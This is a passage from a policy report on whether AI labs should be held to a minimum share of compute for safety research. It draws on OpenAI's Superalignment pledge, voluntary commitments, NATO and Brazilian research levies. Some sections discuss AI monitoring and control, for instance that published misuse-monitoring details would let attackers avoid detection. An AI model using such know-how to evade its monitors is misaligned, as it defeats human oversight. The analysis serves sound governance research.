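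The advantage could shrink if China pooled its companies' chips or if export controls failed, and Parrack considers both objections. josefely argues from game theory that slowing down alone does not work, and looks for ways the two countries could check on each other. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

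Theft complicates the comparison, because a lead is worth little if China can copy the leading model. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could even leave the United States further ahead. A safety floor would help with this only if security work counted towards it. If companies met the floor by diverting resources from serving customers, American capabilities would advance on the same schedule. But if they had to publish the safety research, as in the August plan, Chinese developers would also get any findings that improve capabilities.

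## The record of voluntary commitments

The models of competition between labs predict that a promise without a penalty will not hold for long. AI companies have made many such promises about safety since 2023, but only OpenAI's specified a share of compute. The longest record of a share agreed among equals comes from NATO, whose members have been trying since 2014 to spend an agreed fraction of national income on defence.

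### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), committed the company to spending "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. The team's work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer.

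OpenAI's pledge specified a percentage, a base and a period, but it was still very hard to check. The base was the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledged amount was fixed and would not grow as the company acquired more. But "secured" could mean only the chips already running, or also those on order. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. One person familiar with the team said that nobody told it whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

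These readings differ widely. The table shows what share of OpenAI's current compute each would require, assuming its total compute starts at the 2023 amount and triples every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
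| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI's pledge amounts to less than 1 percent of the company's compute by the fourth year. People who cite the pledge often miss this. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a policy memo that argues for tax credits for safety research, describes it as 20 percent of OpenAI's "compute budget", which sounds like a share that grows with the company. The memo also describes all of the compute as going to the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the pledge.

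#### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the 2023 amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but its leadership routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

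Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Two years later, an investigation by *The New Yorker*, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Most of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned as chief executive, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start.

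OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people within a year of announcing it, days after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved the remaining members to other groups. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. A research team that depends on one executive's influence has a weak claim to chips that other teams also want. A minimum share with an outside auditor would have given the team a rule to appeal to.

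Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. A share of 1 to 2 percent is far too low if OpenAI promised 20 percent in the first year, but it is consistent with a promise to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount is now less than 1 percent of its total, and the company could meet the literal terms of the pledge with very little effort.

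#### What OpenAI has said since

When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn describes their reply as putting more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. In 2026, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

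An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gave a more reassuring account. *OpenAI #16*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes roon as saying that the alignment team still exists and is among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. Roon works on the team, so this may well be true, but roon gave no figure. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does useful alignment work but objects that most of it improves current or near-future models, and he doesn't believe the company has honoured its commitments in this area.

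The figure of 20 percent came up again in August 2026, with a different meaning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new monitoring system for OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. If that work used 10 percent of the company's compute, the monitoring would take another 2 percent. Like the classifiers in Dean and Larsen's example, the monitoring would also be a safeguard rather than research.

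Anthropic appears to be the only leading lab that has published an actual safety share, which it measured at 6 percent of research compute for one week in July 2026. It has not promised to keep the share at that level. Outsiders cannot estimate other labs' shares by counting published papers, because companies publish much less of their capabilities research than of their safety research. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are studying the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI could settle the argument about its pledge fairly easily by having them also examine how it divides its compute.

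### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in the same month as OpenAI's pledge. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and prioritising research on risks to society. None of the commitments set an amount of money or compute.

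In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

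The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, although Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero, because Wang and colleagues used no leaks or press reports and most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything. A company might also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The low average is therefore better evidence that the public could not check the commitments than that companies ignored them. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much of the good behaviour would have happened without the commitments.

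OpenAI's first place suggests that such scores may be a poor way to judge a safety share, because the study covered the period in which OpenAI reportedly left its Superalignment team severely short of compute. One indicator was whether a company "advances AI safety research". The commitment specified no amount, so a company could pass with a small programme as well as a large one. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal, specify the evidence that would show a company had met it, and let the public verify the result. They suggest a public report six months after signing. OpenAI's pledge was closer to a precise goal than the White House commitments were, but it included no public reporting.

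### Promises to pause

Several labs have also promised to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous. These promises require no sacrifice until a model approaches the danger threshold, and companies have been weakening them as that point gets closer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the index.

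Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Five companies also answered a survey, but Alibaba and the three that failed did not.

The grades reflect the views of people already worried about AI risk. The institute has long pressed for strong action on it, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' judgement, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model just because it did not yet know how to make the model safe.

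The race models would predict Anthropic's change. The change also illustrates a risk with floors that start at a capability threshold, such as ptd's 25 percent at 205 points on the Epoch index. A company can agree to such a floor today without giving up much, then revise it before it takes effect. A small floor that began immediately would show much sooner whether the company meant to comply.

### The 2026 accord and the labs' collaboration

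On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems
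- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

None of these is a minimum share of spending or compute. A company whose controls worked could satisfy all four while doing almost no safety research. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could at least discuss a minimum share at those meetings.

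Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as telling companies to police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the accord showed companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

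The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December after meeting the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. These promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

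The deadlines are still an improvement on 2023, because outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, which is much easier to establish than whether it has "advanced" safety research. If the companies hire auditors and give them good access, asking them to check a compute share as well would be a fairly small step. However, the companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, and the accord does not cover Chinese developers or large American ones such as Microsoft and Amazon.

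OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also begun working together on safety without the government. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the partnerships had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). Lehane compared them to the aviation industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades, and said that collective safety mattered more than first getting an exemption from antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models before release.

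Lehane's reported remarks do not commit the three labs to a share of compute or to a jointly funded research body. Sharing test results and warnings is also easier than giving up compute. A lab that tells its rivals about a new way to attack models loses little and gets similar warnings in return, whereas a lab that gives up a fifth of its compute has less for its other work every day. The collaboration is therefore weak evidence that the same labs would keep to a minimum safety share.

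### NATO's spending targets

NATO's members are sovereign states, and no court can fine them for spending too little on defence. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, a few months after Russia seized Crimea, the members agreed that any of them spending less than 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence would "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. Their defence ministers had set the same target in 2006, with little effect.

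The table shows how many members met the guideline, using the figures first published in NATO's annual reports. NATO has since revised some of these figures. The 2025 figure is NATO's forecast from August of that year and covers every member except Iceland, which has no armed forces.

| Year | Members at 2 percent or more |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2020 | 11 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 7 |
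| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 22 |
| 2025 | 31 (forecast) |

After eight years, only four more members met the guideline than at the start. The 2020 peak was partly due to the pandemic, which shrank economies and so raised defence spending as a share of GDP without any extra spending. In 2022, a couple of members that had expected to reach 2 percent missed it because their economies grew faster than forecast. An AI lab's compute changes far more from year to year than a country's GDP does, so a minimum safety share of compute would produce many more accidental passes and failures.

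#### What counts as defence

NATO has a common definition of defence spending and publishes figures for every member, which is much more than AI companies have. Governments have still used the definition to raise their reported spending. It includes pensions for retired soldiers, for example, which do nothing for a country's present strength. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in 2016 that Britain would have missed the 2 percent target in 2015 if it had not begun counting items such as war pensions, although NATO's rules allowed the change. A second guideline, that a fifth of defence spending should go to major equipment and related research, makes it harder to meet the target with salaries and pensions alone.

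In June 2025, at a summit in The Hague, NATO members raised their spending target to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core defence, and up to 1.5 percent can go to a looser category that includes protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the defence industry. Italian officials soon suggested that a planned bridge to Sicily, costing about €13.5 billion, might qualify. Spain's government said it could meet its military obligations with 2.1 percent and would not raise spending to 5 percent.

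The looser category probably made a high target easier to accept, since governments were already paying for much of what it covers. Labs might likewise accept a high safety floor more easily if they could count product security or the classifiers they already run. NATO's split at least keeps the two kinds of spending apart, so a member cannot count a bridge toward the 3.5 percent.

#### What moved spending

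The timing suggests that the threat from Russia raised defence spending more than the promise did. The number of members meeting the guideline was falling until 2022, then tripled within two years of Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Geography also supports this explanation. All the members had accepted the same guideline, but in 2024 Poland, which borders Russia and Ukraine, spent about 4 percent of GDP on defence, while Spain spent less than 1.5 percent. Pressure from the United States also mattered, especially Trump's threats not to defend members that paid too little. His influence is hard to separate from Russia's, because the largest increases came when European governments feared both.

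The guideline was still somewhat useful. It gave voters, journalists and other governments a single number to cite when criticising a member that fell behind, and it gave governments a target when they suddenly wanted to spend more. AI labs also react to scares, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, though no agreement required it to. If a minimum safety share had been written down before the next such incident, companies might be more willing to start meeting it afterwards.

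Military allies have stronger reasons than rival labs to keep a promise of this kind. Polish tanks help defend Germany, and Germany loses nothing when Poland buys them. Rival labs also benefit from one another's safety work, but they compete for the same customers. NATO members face a common enemy outside the alliance, while much of the danger from AI would come from the labs' own products, and their executives have reasons to play that danger down. NATO members' promises are also easier to check, because parliaments approve military budgets and government statisticians measure GDP, whereas OpenAI has never published the total behind its 20 percent pledge.

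The labs have some advantages over NATO. Six companies signed the 2026 accord, compared with NATO's 32 members, and a company can reassign chips in weeks, while an army needs years to recruit soldiers and buy equipment. But the labs have no equivalent of the United States, which other NATO members depend on and which can threaten to withdraw its protection. Nvidia comes closest, because it could refuse to sell chips to a lab that broke the agreement, but it would lose the sale and has not promised to refuse.

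## Telling safety research from capabilities research

An inspector enforcing a safety floor would have a harder job than someone checking NATO members' defence spending, because one experiment can be both safety research and capabilities research. The people who know most about the experiment also work for the company that wants to pass the inspection. NATO's members can disagree about whether a bridge to Sicily counts as defence, but they can easily verify that the project is a bridge.

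Relabelling is the main weakness of a floor because it is so easy. Hiding chips or shrinking the base takes a real change, such as moving work to an affiliate, while a company can relabel a project by editing a database entry. Firms in other industries have relabelled ordinary spending as research when a tax break depended on it. Penalties for false reports would deter plain lies, but a company that is generous about how much of a mixed project counts as safety research may not be lying.

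EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work when it published its own compute figures in September. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can verify the amount of compute by counting chips and hours, but that count doesn't show whether the compute was used to make a model more honest or better at writing code.

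Giving auditors more access would only partly help. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. Even an auditor who had read every line of code might not know how to classify the research, and the researcher who wrote the code might not know either.

The European Union already has a version of this problem. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that the regulator still enforces definitions that the companies partly set themselves. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would show a company's choices, such as what it means by "safe" and when it stops testing, without dictating them. For a safety floor, the equivalent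 would be a public record of how each company classified its disputed projects.

### Three borderline activities

Training a model to follow instructions can serve both safety and capabilities. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out a four-step approach to controlling what an advanced AI is motivated to do, starting with making sure it follows instructions in situations where it has no real chance of successfully going rogue. But the same training also made language models far more useful. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. A company could sincerely record such training as either safety or capabilities research, and would do it even without a minimum safety share because customers want it.

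Evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves or what it can do, are also hard to classify. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses them to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, and what its next round of safety training should focus on. It distinguishes a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm from its specific capabilities. If an inspector counted only tests of propensity, a test of whether a model can break into computer systems would not count, even though it could warn the company of a serious danger. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do also have to get the best performance out of it, and the capabilities team can use what they learn.

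Capabilities research can improve safety monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Because the assessments improve as the model does, a company could claim part of the cost of training a smarter model as safety research. An inspector should reject that argument, since it would apply to almost any work that made a model smarter.

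The same method shows a problem with measuring safety work in GPU-hours. Self-assessment takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. Anthropic uses it alongside other safeguards, but a company that replaced a separate classifier with it would report less safety compute even if it caught just as much misuse.

### Classifying the work

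One way to handle such cases is to write a definition for auditors to apply. Westover and Sheffield wrote one for a cap on capabilities compute, and they wanted it to pass three tests. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI substantially. Second, the restriction should still do so if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

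They point out that a definition that counted everything an AI company does as capabilities would pass all three. They prefer a more complicated one because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they care little about how the definition treats activities that use little compute.

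Under a safety floor, the same preference would mean that a doubtful project did not count towards the required share. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider simplifying it by dropping one or both of the narrow exemptions and counting the exempted work as capabilities. Without an exemption for safety research, a cap would still work, but a floor would have nothing left to require.

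Auditors could use the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose to apply a definition of safety research. The entry for each research job would include its code and datasets, and would link to any AI agent that started it and to the jobs and agents it started. These links could help an auditor see where the results went. If data from a safety project turned up in the training run for the next flagship model, that would be better evidence of the project's purpose than its title. The logs would not show ideas that a researcher carried from one project to another.

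Dean and Larsen's rule for sorting jobs counts work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capabilities work, but they also describe non-capabilities research as work with "minimal" effects on capabilities. A lot of mixed research could fall between the two. They say the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute to greatly advance capabilities. That is reasonable for a cap, but under a floor, the disputed work might decide whether a company meets it.

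Besides the random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects, weighted by compute, the public report would give an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Suppose a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research. The chance that at least one of 30 independent draws would land on a mislabelled project is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent.

That assumes readers would recognise such a project from its description. If they recognised only one in five, the chance of catching any would fall to 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent. Later reports might not help much, since readers who accepted a description once would probably accept it again. Random sampling therefore works well against crude relabelling but much less well against projects that are hard to judge.

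Dean and Larsen consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Their estimate of about 6 percent error therefore assumes additional auditing. They list remaining risks, including deception by executives and conspiracies hidden from a company's leaders. But they expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully to be sure they aren't lying in the reports.

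The estimate of 6 percent may be too low for a safety floor. Dean and Larsen only need to separate capabilities research from everything else. Auditors of a floor would also have to separate safety research from exempt product work, which could add more errors.

### Publication instead of classification

The AI Futures Project's August plan would avoid most of the need to separate safety research from capabilities research by making companies publish the code and results of whatever they ran on the required safety compute. The group expects this to deter capabilities research, because a company would pay for all of it but share the benefits with its rivals.

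However, a company subject to a floor has to use the compute for something it publishes, so it gives up that compute whichever project it chooses. Suppose a capabilities project would be worth 10 to the company if kept secret and 2 if published, because the company would still have a short head start. If a published safety project would be worth only 1, the company would choose the capabilities project. Publication greatly reduces the reward for capabilities research, but not necessarily below the reward for safety research. A short publishing deadline would help by reducing the head start.

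The incentive also differs between companies. A leader with valuable secrets has a lot to lose by publishing them, while a company that already releases its models and methods could count its ordinary capabilities research towards the floor without changing what it does.

The main drawback of publication, which the group acknowledges, is that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, guesses that labs already have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too close to their training secrets. Tan's main example is how little Anthropic revealed in a post about shaping Claude's motivations. This is slim evidence, but the guess fits the group's worry.

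Some safety research would also be less useful once published. If a company described exactly how it monitors its models for misuse, attackers could learn how to avoid detection. The August plan lets auditors approve exceptions, but the auditors would then have to judge whether the secret part contained any capabilities progress, which brings back some of the classification the plan was supposed to avoid.

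The AI Futures Project mentions a stricter option, banning safety research outside the published share, when discussing its separate proposal to limit which models may do AI research. The ban would stop a company from claiming a safety exemption for secret capabilities work, but it would also stop any safety research the company could not publish, which could include most of Tan's warehouse.

Classification lets companies keep more secrets. Lifland considers public reports of compute use desirable but not strictly necessary, as long as auditors verify the records. A company could therefore show its most sensitive safety research to an auditor without revealing it to rivals.

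### Ten projects under both rules

Suppose a company divides its research compute among ten projects and labels seven as safety research. Under the classification rule, a project counts as safety research only if auditors find that it has minimal effects on capabilities. Under the publication rule, whatever the company publishes counts, and at first it publishes only what it wouldn't mind its rivals having.

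| Project | Share of research compute | Company's label | Classification rule | Publication rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the next flagship model | 50% | capabilities | no | no |
| Experiments on faster training methods | 16% | capabilities | no | no |
| Generating data to improve coding | 9% | capabilities | no | no |
| Training models to follow instructions | 8% | safety | no | no |
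| Developing better monitors for misuse | 4% | safety | counts | no |
| Testing hacking ability | 3% | safety | no | no |
| Studying the flagship model's inner workings | 3% | safety | counts | no |
| A method that improves both honesty and long tasks | 3% | safety | no | counts |
| Testing how often models deceive users | 2% | safety | counts | counts |
| Studying deception in an older public model | 2% | safety | counts | counts |
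| **Reported safety share** | | **25%** | **11%** | **7%** |

The company exactly meets a 25 percent floor by its own labels. Auditors would find 11 percent under the classification rule and 7 percent under the publication rule. Only the last two projects, which use 4 percent of the compute, count as safety research under both rules.

A single decision by the auditors can greatly change these results. If they accepted instruction training as safety research, the share under the classification rule would rise from 11 to 19 percent. If they let the company withhold details of its monitors and its study of the flagship model, the share under the publication rule would rise from 7 to 14 percent.

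The company could also raise its share in response to the rules. To reach 25 percent under the classification rule, it would have to move another 14 percent of its research compute into work that auditors accepted. Under the publication rule, it could reach 25 percent without running any new experiments by publishing the other four projects it calls safety research. Or it could publish its experiments on faster training, which would raise its share from 7 to 23 percent and help its rivals build more capable models.

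### Errors under low and high floors

With a 5 percent floor, the company would pass under either rule. Auditors could reject every doubtful project, because the company has enough undisputed safety research without them. Wrongly accepting a project would also do little harm, since the floor covers only 5 percent of the research compute. This is why the AI Futures Project starts at about that level.

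Measurement error can exceed a low floor. If Dean and Larsen's 6 percent means six percentage points of the total on which the floor is based, a company that reported 5 percent might be doing no safety research, while one that reported 25 percent would be doing at least 19 percent. A low floor is therefore more useful for testing the audit than for guaranteeing a certain amount of safety research.

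With a 25 percent floor, mistakes in either direction do more harm. If auditors accept all the company's labels, 14 of the 25 points come from work that a strict definition would exclude, and the company need not do anything new. If they reject all the doubtful work, the company has to expand its undisputed safety research from 11 to 25 percent. It would probably keep training models to follow instructions, because customers want that, but it might drop the method that makes models more honest, which would no longer count toward the floor. Westover and Sheffield's strictness is safer for a cap, where the main danger is letting capabilities research through. Under a high floor, the same strictness could discourage safety research that also improves models.

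Partial credit would make each decision less important. If auditors gave half credit to the three doubtful projects (instruction training, hacking tests and the honesty method), the company's share under the classification rule would be 18 percent. A dispute over whether instruction training deserved half credit or none would then move the total by 4 percentage points instead of 8. But auditors would have to estimate how much a project helps capabilities, which is harder than deciding whether it helps at all. Even rough estimates could be valuable, because uncertainty about spillovers was so harmful in Gan's model.

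A regulator could also combine the two rules by counting undisputed safety research even if it stayed secret, and mixed research only if the company published it. Pure capabilities research would never count. The invented company would start at 14 percent and could keep its monitoring methods secret from attackers. It could reach 25 percent without doing any new research, but only by publishing its hacking tests and the way it trains models to follow instructions.

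## Research obligations in oil and electricity law

Since the late 1990s, Brazil has required oil and electricity companies to put a percentage of their revenue toward research. For oil companies, the requirement applies only to revenue from large fields. Regulators decide which projects count. A Canadian board has imposed a similar duty on oil projects off Newfoundland since 2004. A government can therefore keep a required research share in force for decades.

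None of these companies fell behind competitors by funding the required research, though. Partners in an oil field share its research duty, and each sells its oil on a world market that a rival's research barely affects. Brazilian power distributors have regional monopolies. Much of the required research also helps the company that pays for it, for instance by getting more oil out of an old field. An AI lab that moves chips from its next model to safety research has more to lose, so these laws are more useful for deciding how to administer a minimum safety share than for predicting whether rivals would accept one.

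### Brazil's oil clause

The duty is a clause in a company's contract to produce oil and gas, and ANP, the national oil regulator, enforces it. In a technical note on revising its rules, ANP (2025) explains that under an ordinary concession the duty applies only to fields that pay the "special participation", a levy on very high output or profits. The company owes 1 percent of such a field's gross revenue. Production-sharing contracts, under which the state takes part of the oil, also carry a 1 percent duty but have no such threshold. A 2010 contract with Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, sets the rate at 0.5 percent, also without a threshold.

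Oil fields can move in and out of the research obligation. The Marlim field generated an obligation in late 2024 after nine quarters without one, according to the regulator's annual report, *Relatório Anual de Tecnologia e Meio Ambiente 2024* (Fonseca, Lima and colleagues, 2024). An AI floor that applied only above a certain revenue or amount of compute would have the same problem with labs near the threshold.

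Oil companies' research obligations in Brazil have totaled R$34.4 billion since 1998, and Petrobras accounts for 79 percent of that. The 2024 obligation was R$4.2 billion, or about $800 million. For the first three quarters of 2025, ANP (2026) reported another R$3.4 billion. The amount rises and falls with oil revenue, not with decisions about how much oil research Brazil needs. It fell from R$1.4 billion in 2014 to R$0.9 billion in 2016, then rose from R$1.5 billion in 2020 to R$4.4 billion in 2022.

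#### Who does the research

The contracts also say who must receive the money. The terms depend on the bidding round in which the company won the field.

| Contract | Universities and research institutes | Brazilian companies | Company's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concessions, rounds 0 to 10 | at least 50% | no minimum | up to 50% |
| Concessions, rounds 11 to 13, and first production-sharing round | at least 50% | at least 10% | up to 40% |
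| Later concessions and production-sharing contracts | 30–40% | 30–40% | 20–40% |
| 2010 Petrobras contract | 100% | none | none |

An oil company can spend the portion shown in the last column on its own laboratories. Of the spending that companies declared for 2023, 52 percent went to accredited institutes and 32 percent stayed with the oil companies. Brazilian companies, many of them suppliers, received 14 percent, and the remaining 2 percent went to Brazilian companies working with institutes.

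The suppliers' share is low partly because contracts keep their original terms until they expire. The Tupi field, part of a concession from 2000, generated 29 percent of the total 2024 obligation, and its contract sets no minimum for suppliers. Writing a minimum into long contracts makes it harder for later governments to weaken, but also harder for them to correct.

Partners in an oil field are jointly liable, and the regulator releases them from the duty only when all of them have met it. This gives each company a reason to check on the others. Oil partners already share a field's accounts, but rival AI labs would have to open their compute records to one another before they could make similar checks.

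#### What counts

The current rules are in Resolution 918, which ANP (2023) adopted in March 2023. Basic research, applied research, experimental development, prototypes and pilot plants all qualify without prior approval. A company needs permission first for less clear cases, such as building laboratories, training students or "non-routine" engineering, and the regulator has 45 days to decide. A company unsure whether a project qualifies can also ask in advance and get an answer within 60 days, though an AI lab could finish many experiments during either wait.

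Environmental research counts toward the obligation only if it goes beyond what environmental agencies already require of the company and contributes to science or technology. A similar exclusion would work well for AI, where a minimum safety share could exclude tests that a lab must run anyway to comply with another law.

The rules accept oil research but also research on renewable energy and decarbonisation, which companies now do more of. They started 15 projects on energy efficiency and the energy transition in 2020 and 97 in 2024. The combined value of these and environmental protection projects rose from R$265 million to R$1.9 billion. Brazil may well prefer this research, but the use of the money has changed considerably while the rate has stayed at 1 percent. Spending under a safety floor could similarly shift towards whichever AI problem most worried the government of the day.

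Brazil does not let companies keep the results as trade secrets, although they can patent them. The regulator publishes each project's title, aim, cost and participants immediately, but keeps the technical information confidential for five years after the project ends and can extend this period by another five. An AI lab's methods would be obsolete after five years, so a similar rule for a safety floor would need a delay of months.

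#### How the regulator checks

A company sends in a work plan within 90 days of starting a project and a technical and financial report within 120 days of finishing it. It also files a yearly report on all its spending. The regulator can inspect laboratories with 15 days' notice and can order the company to hire an independent auditor, whose fee counts towards the research obligation.

Companies appear to comply almost perfectly before the regulator audits their spending. They declared R$3.9 billion for 2023, about what they owed. In the latest completed audit, which covered 1,416 Petrobras projects that ended between 2015 and 2018, the regulator rejected about 30 percent of the declared spending. If it rejected the same proportion for 2023, only R$2.7 billion would count.

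Most of the rejected spending was money that the projects had received and never used. Other common reasons for rejection, according to Fonseca and colleagues, were vague descriptions of purchases or staff and services that the rules did not allow. These rejections are poor evidence on whether companies relabelled ordinary engineering as research, because the checks have concentrated on invoices, which could be perfect even if the work was relabelled.

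The audit of those Petrobras projects closed in July 2024, after an appeal, about nine years after the oldest project ended. Companies have to keep a project's records for only five years after it ends. The next audit, which began in 2024, covers 1,668 projects that ended between 2019 and 2021 and had a total value of R$6.1 billion.

The regulator's own auditors criticised its oversight in 2016. In 2023 they found that it had not followed their recommendations and that the problem had grown worse, because it lacked a proper computer system. Brazil's federal audit court complained that the programme had no clear medium- or long-term goals and that ineffective oversight was discouraging real innovation. A further technical note, ANP (2025), summarises a consultation whose 29 respondents broadly described the checks as slow, laborious and more concerned with accounts than with results. Companies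 and institutes that spend the money have an interest in lighter accounting, but the audit court does not, and it reached much the same view.

The regulator has since built software that checks expenses automatically, so its staff can spend more time judging the research. It has also tried two new kinds of audit, one of how Petrobras manages its projects and one of a research institute's technical work.

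#### What happens to unspent money

Companies have 18 months to spend each year's obligation, from January of the year in which it arises to June of the next. Under concessions and production-sharing contracts, companies must add any shortfall to the next year's obligation, with interest at Brazil's benchmark rate. The same interest applies to spending that the regulator rejects. A company that overspends can carry the surplus forward as a credit. Under the stricter 2010 Petrobras contract, money not spent in time goes to the Treasury with a 30 percent surcharge, unless the delay was outside the company's control.

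Charging interest works tolerably well when a year's delay does little harm, but it would work badly for AI. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, owes 25 for safety research and does none. At 15 percent interest, it would owe about 29 units the following year on top of that year's obligation. If its compute had tripled to 300 units, the debt would be less than 10 percent of the total, down from 25 percent when it was due. The debt would have to triple to be as large a share of the lab's compute, and even then the research would come too late for the models the lab had built in the meantime.

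#### Results

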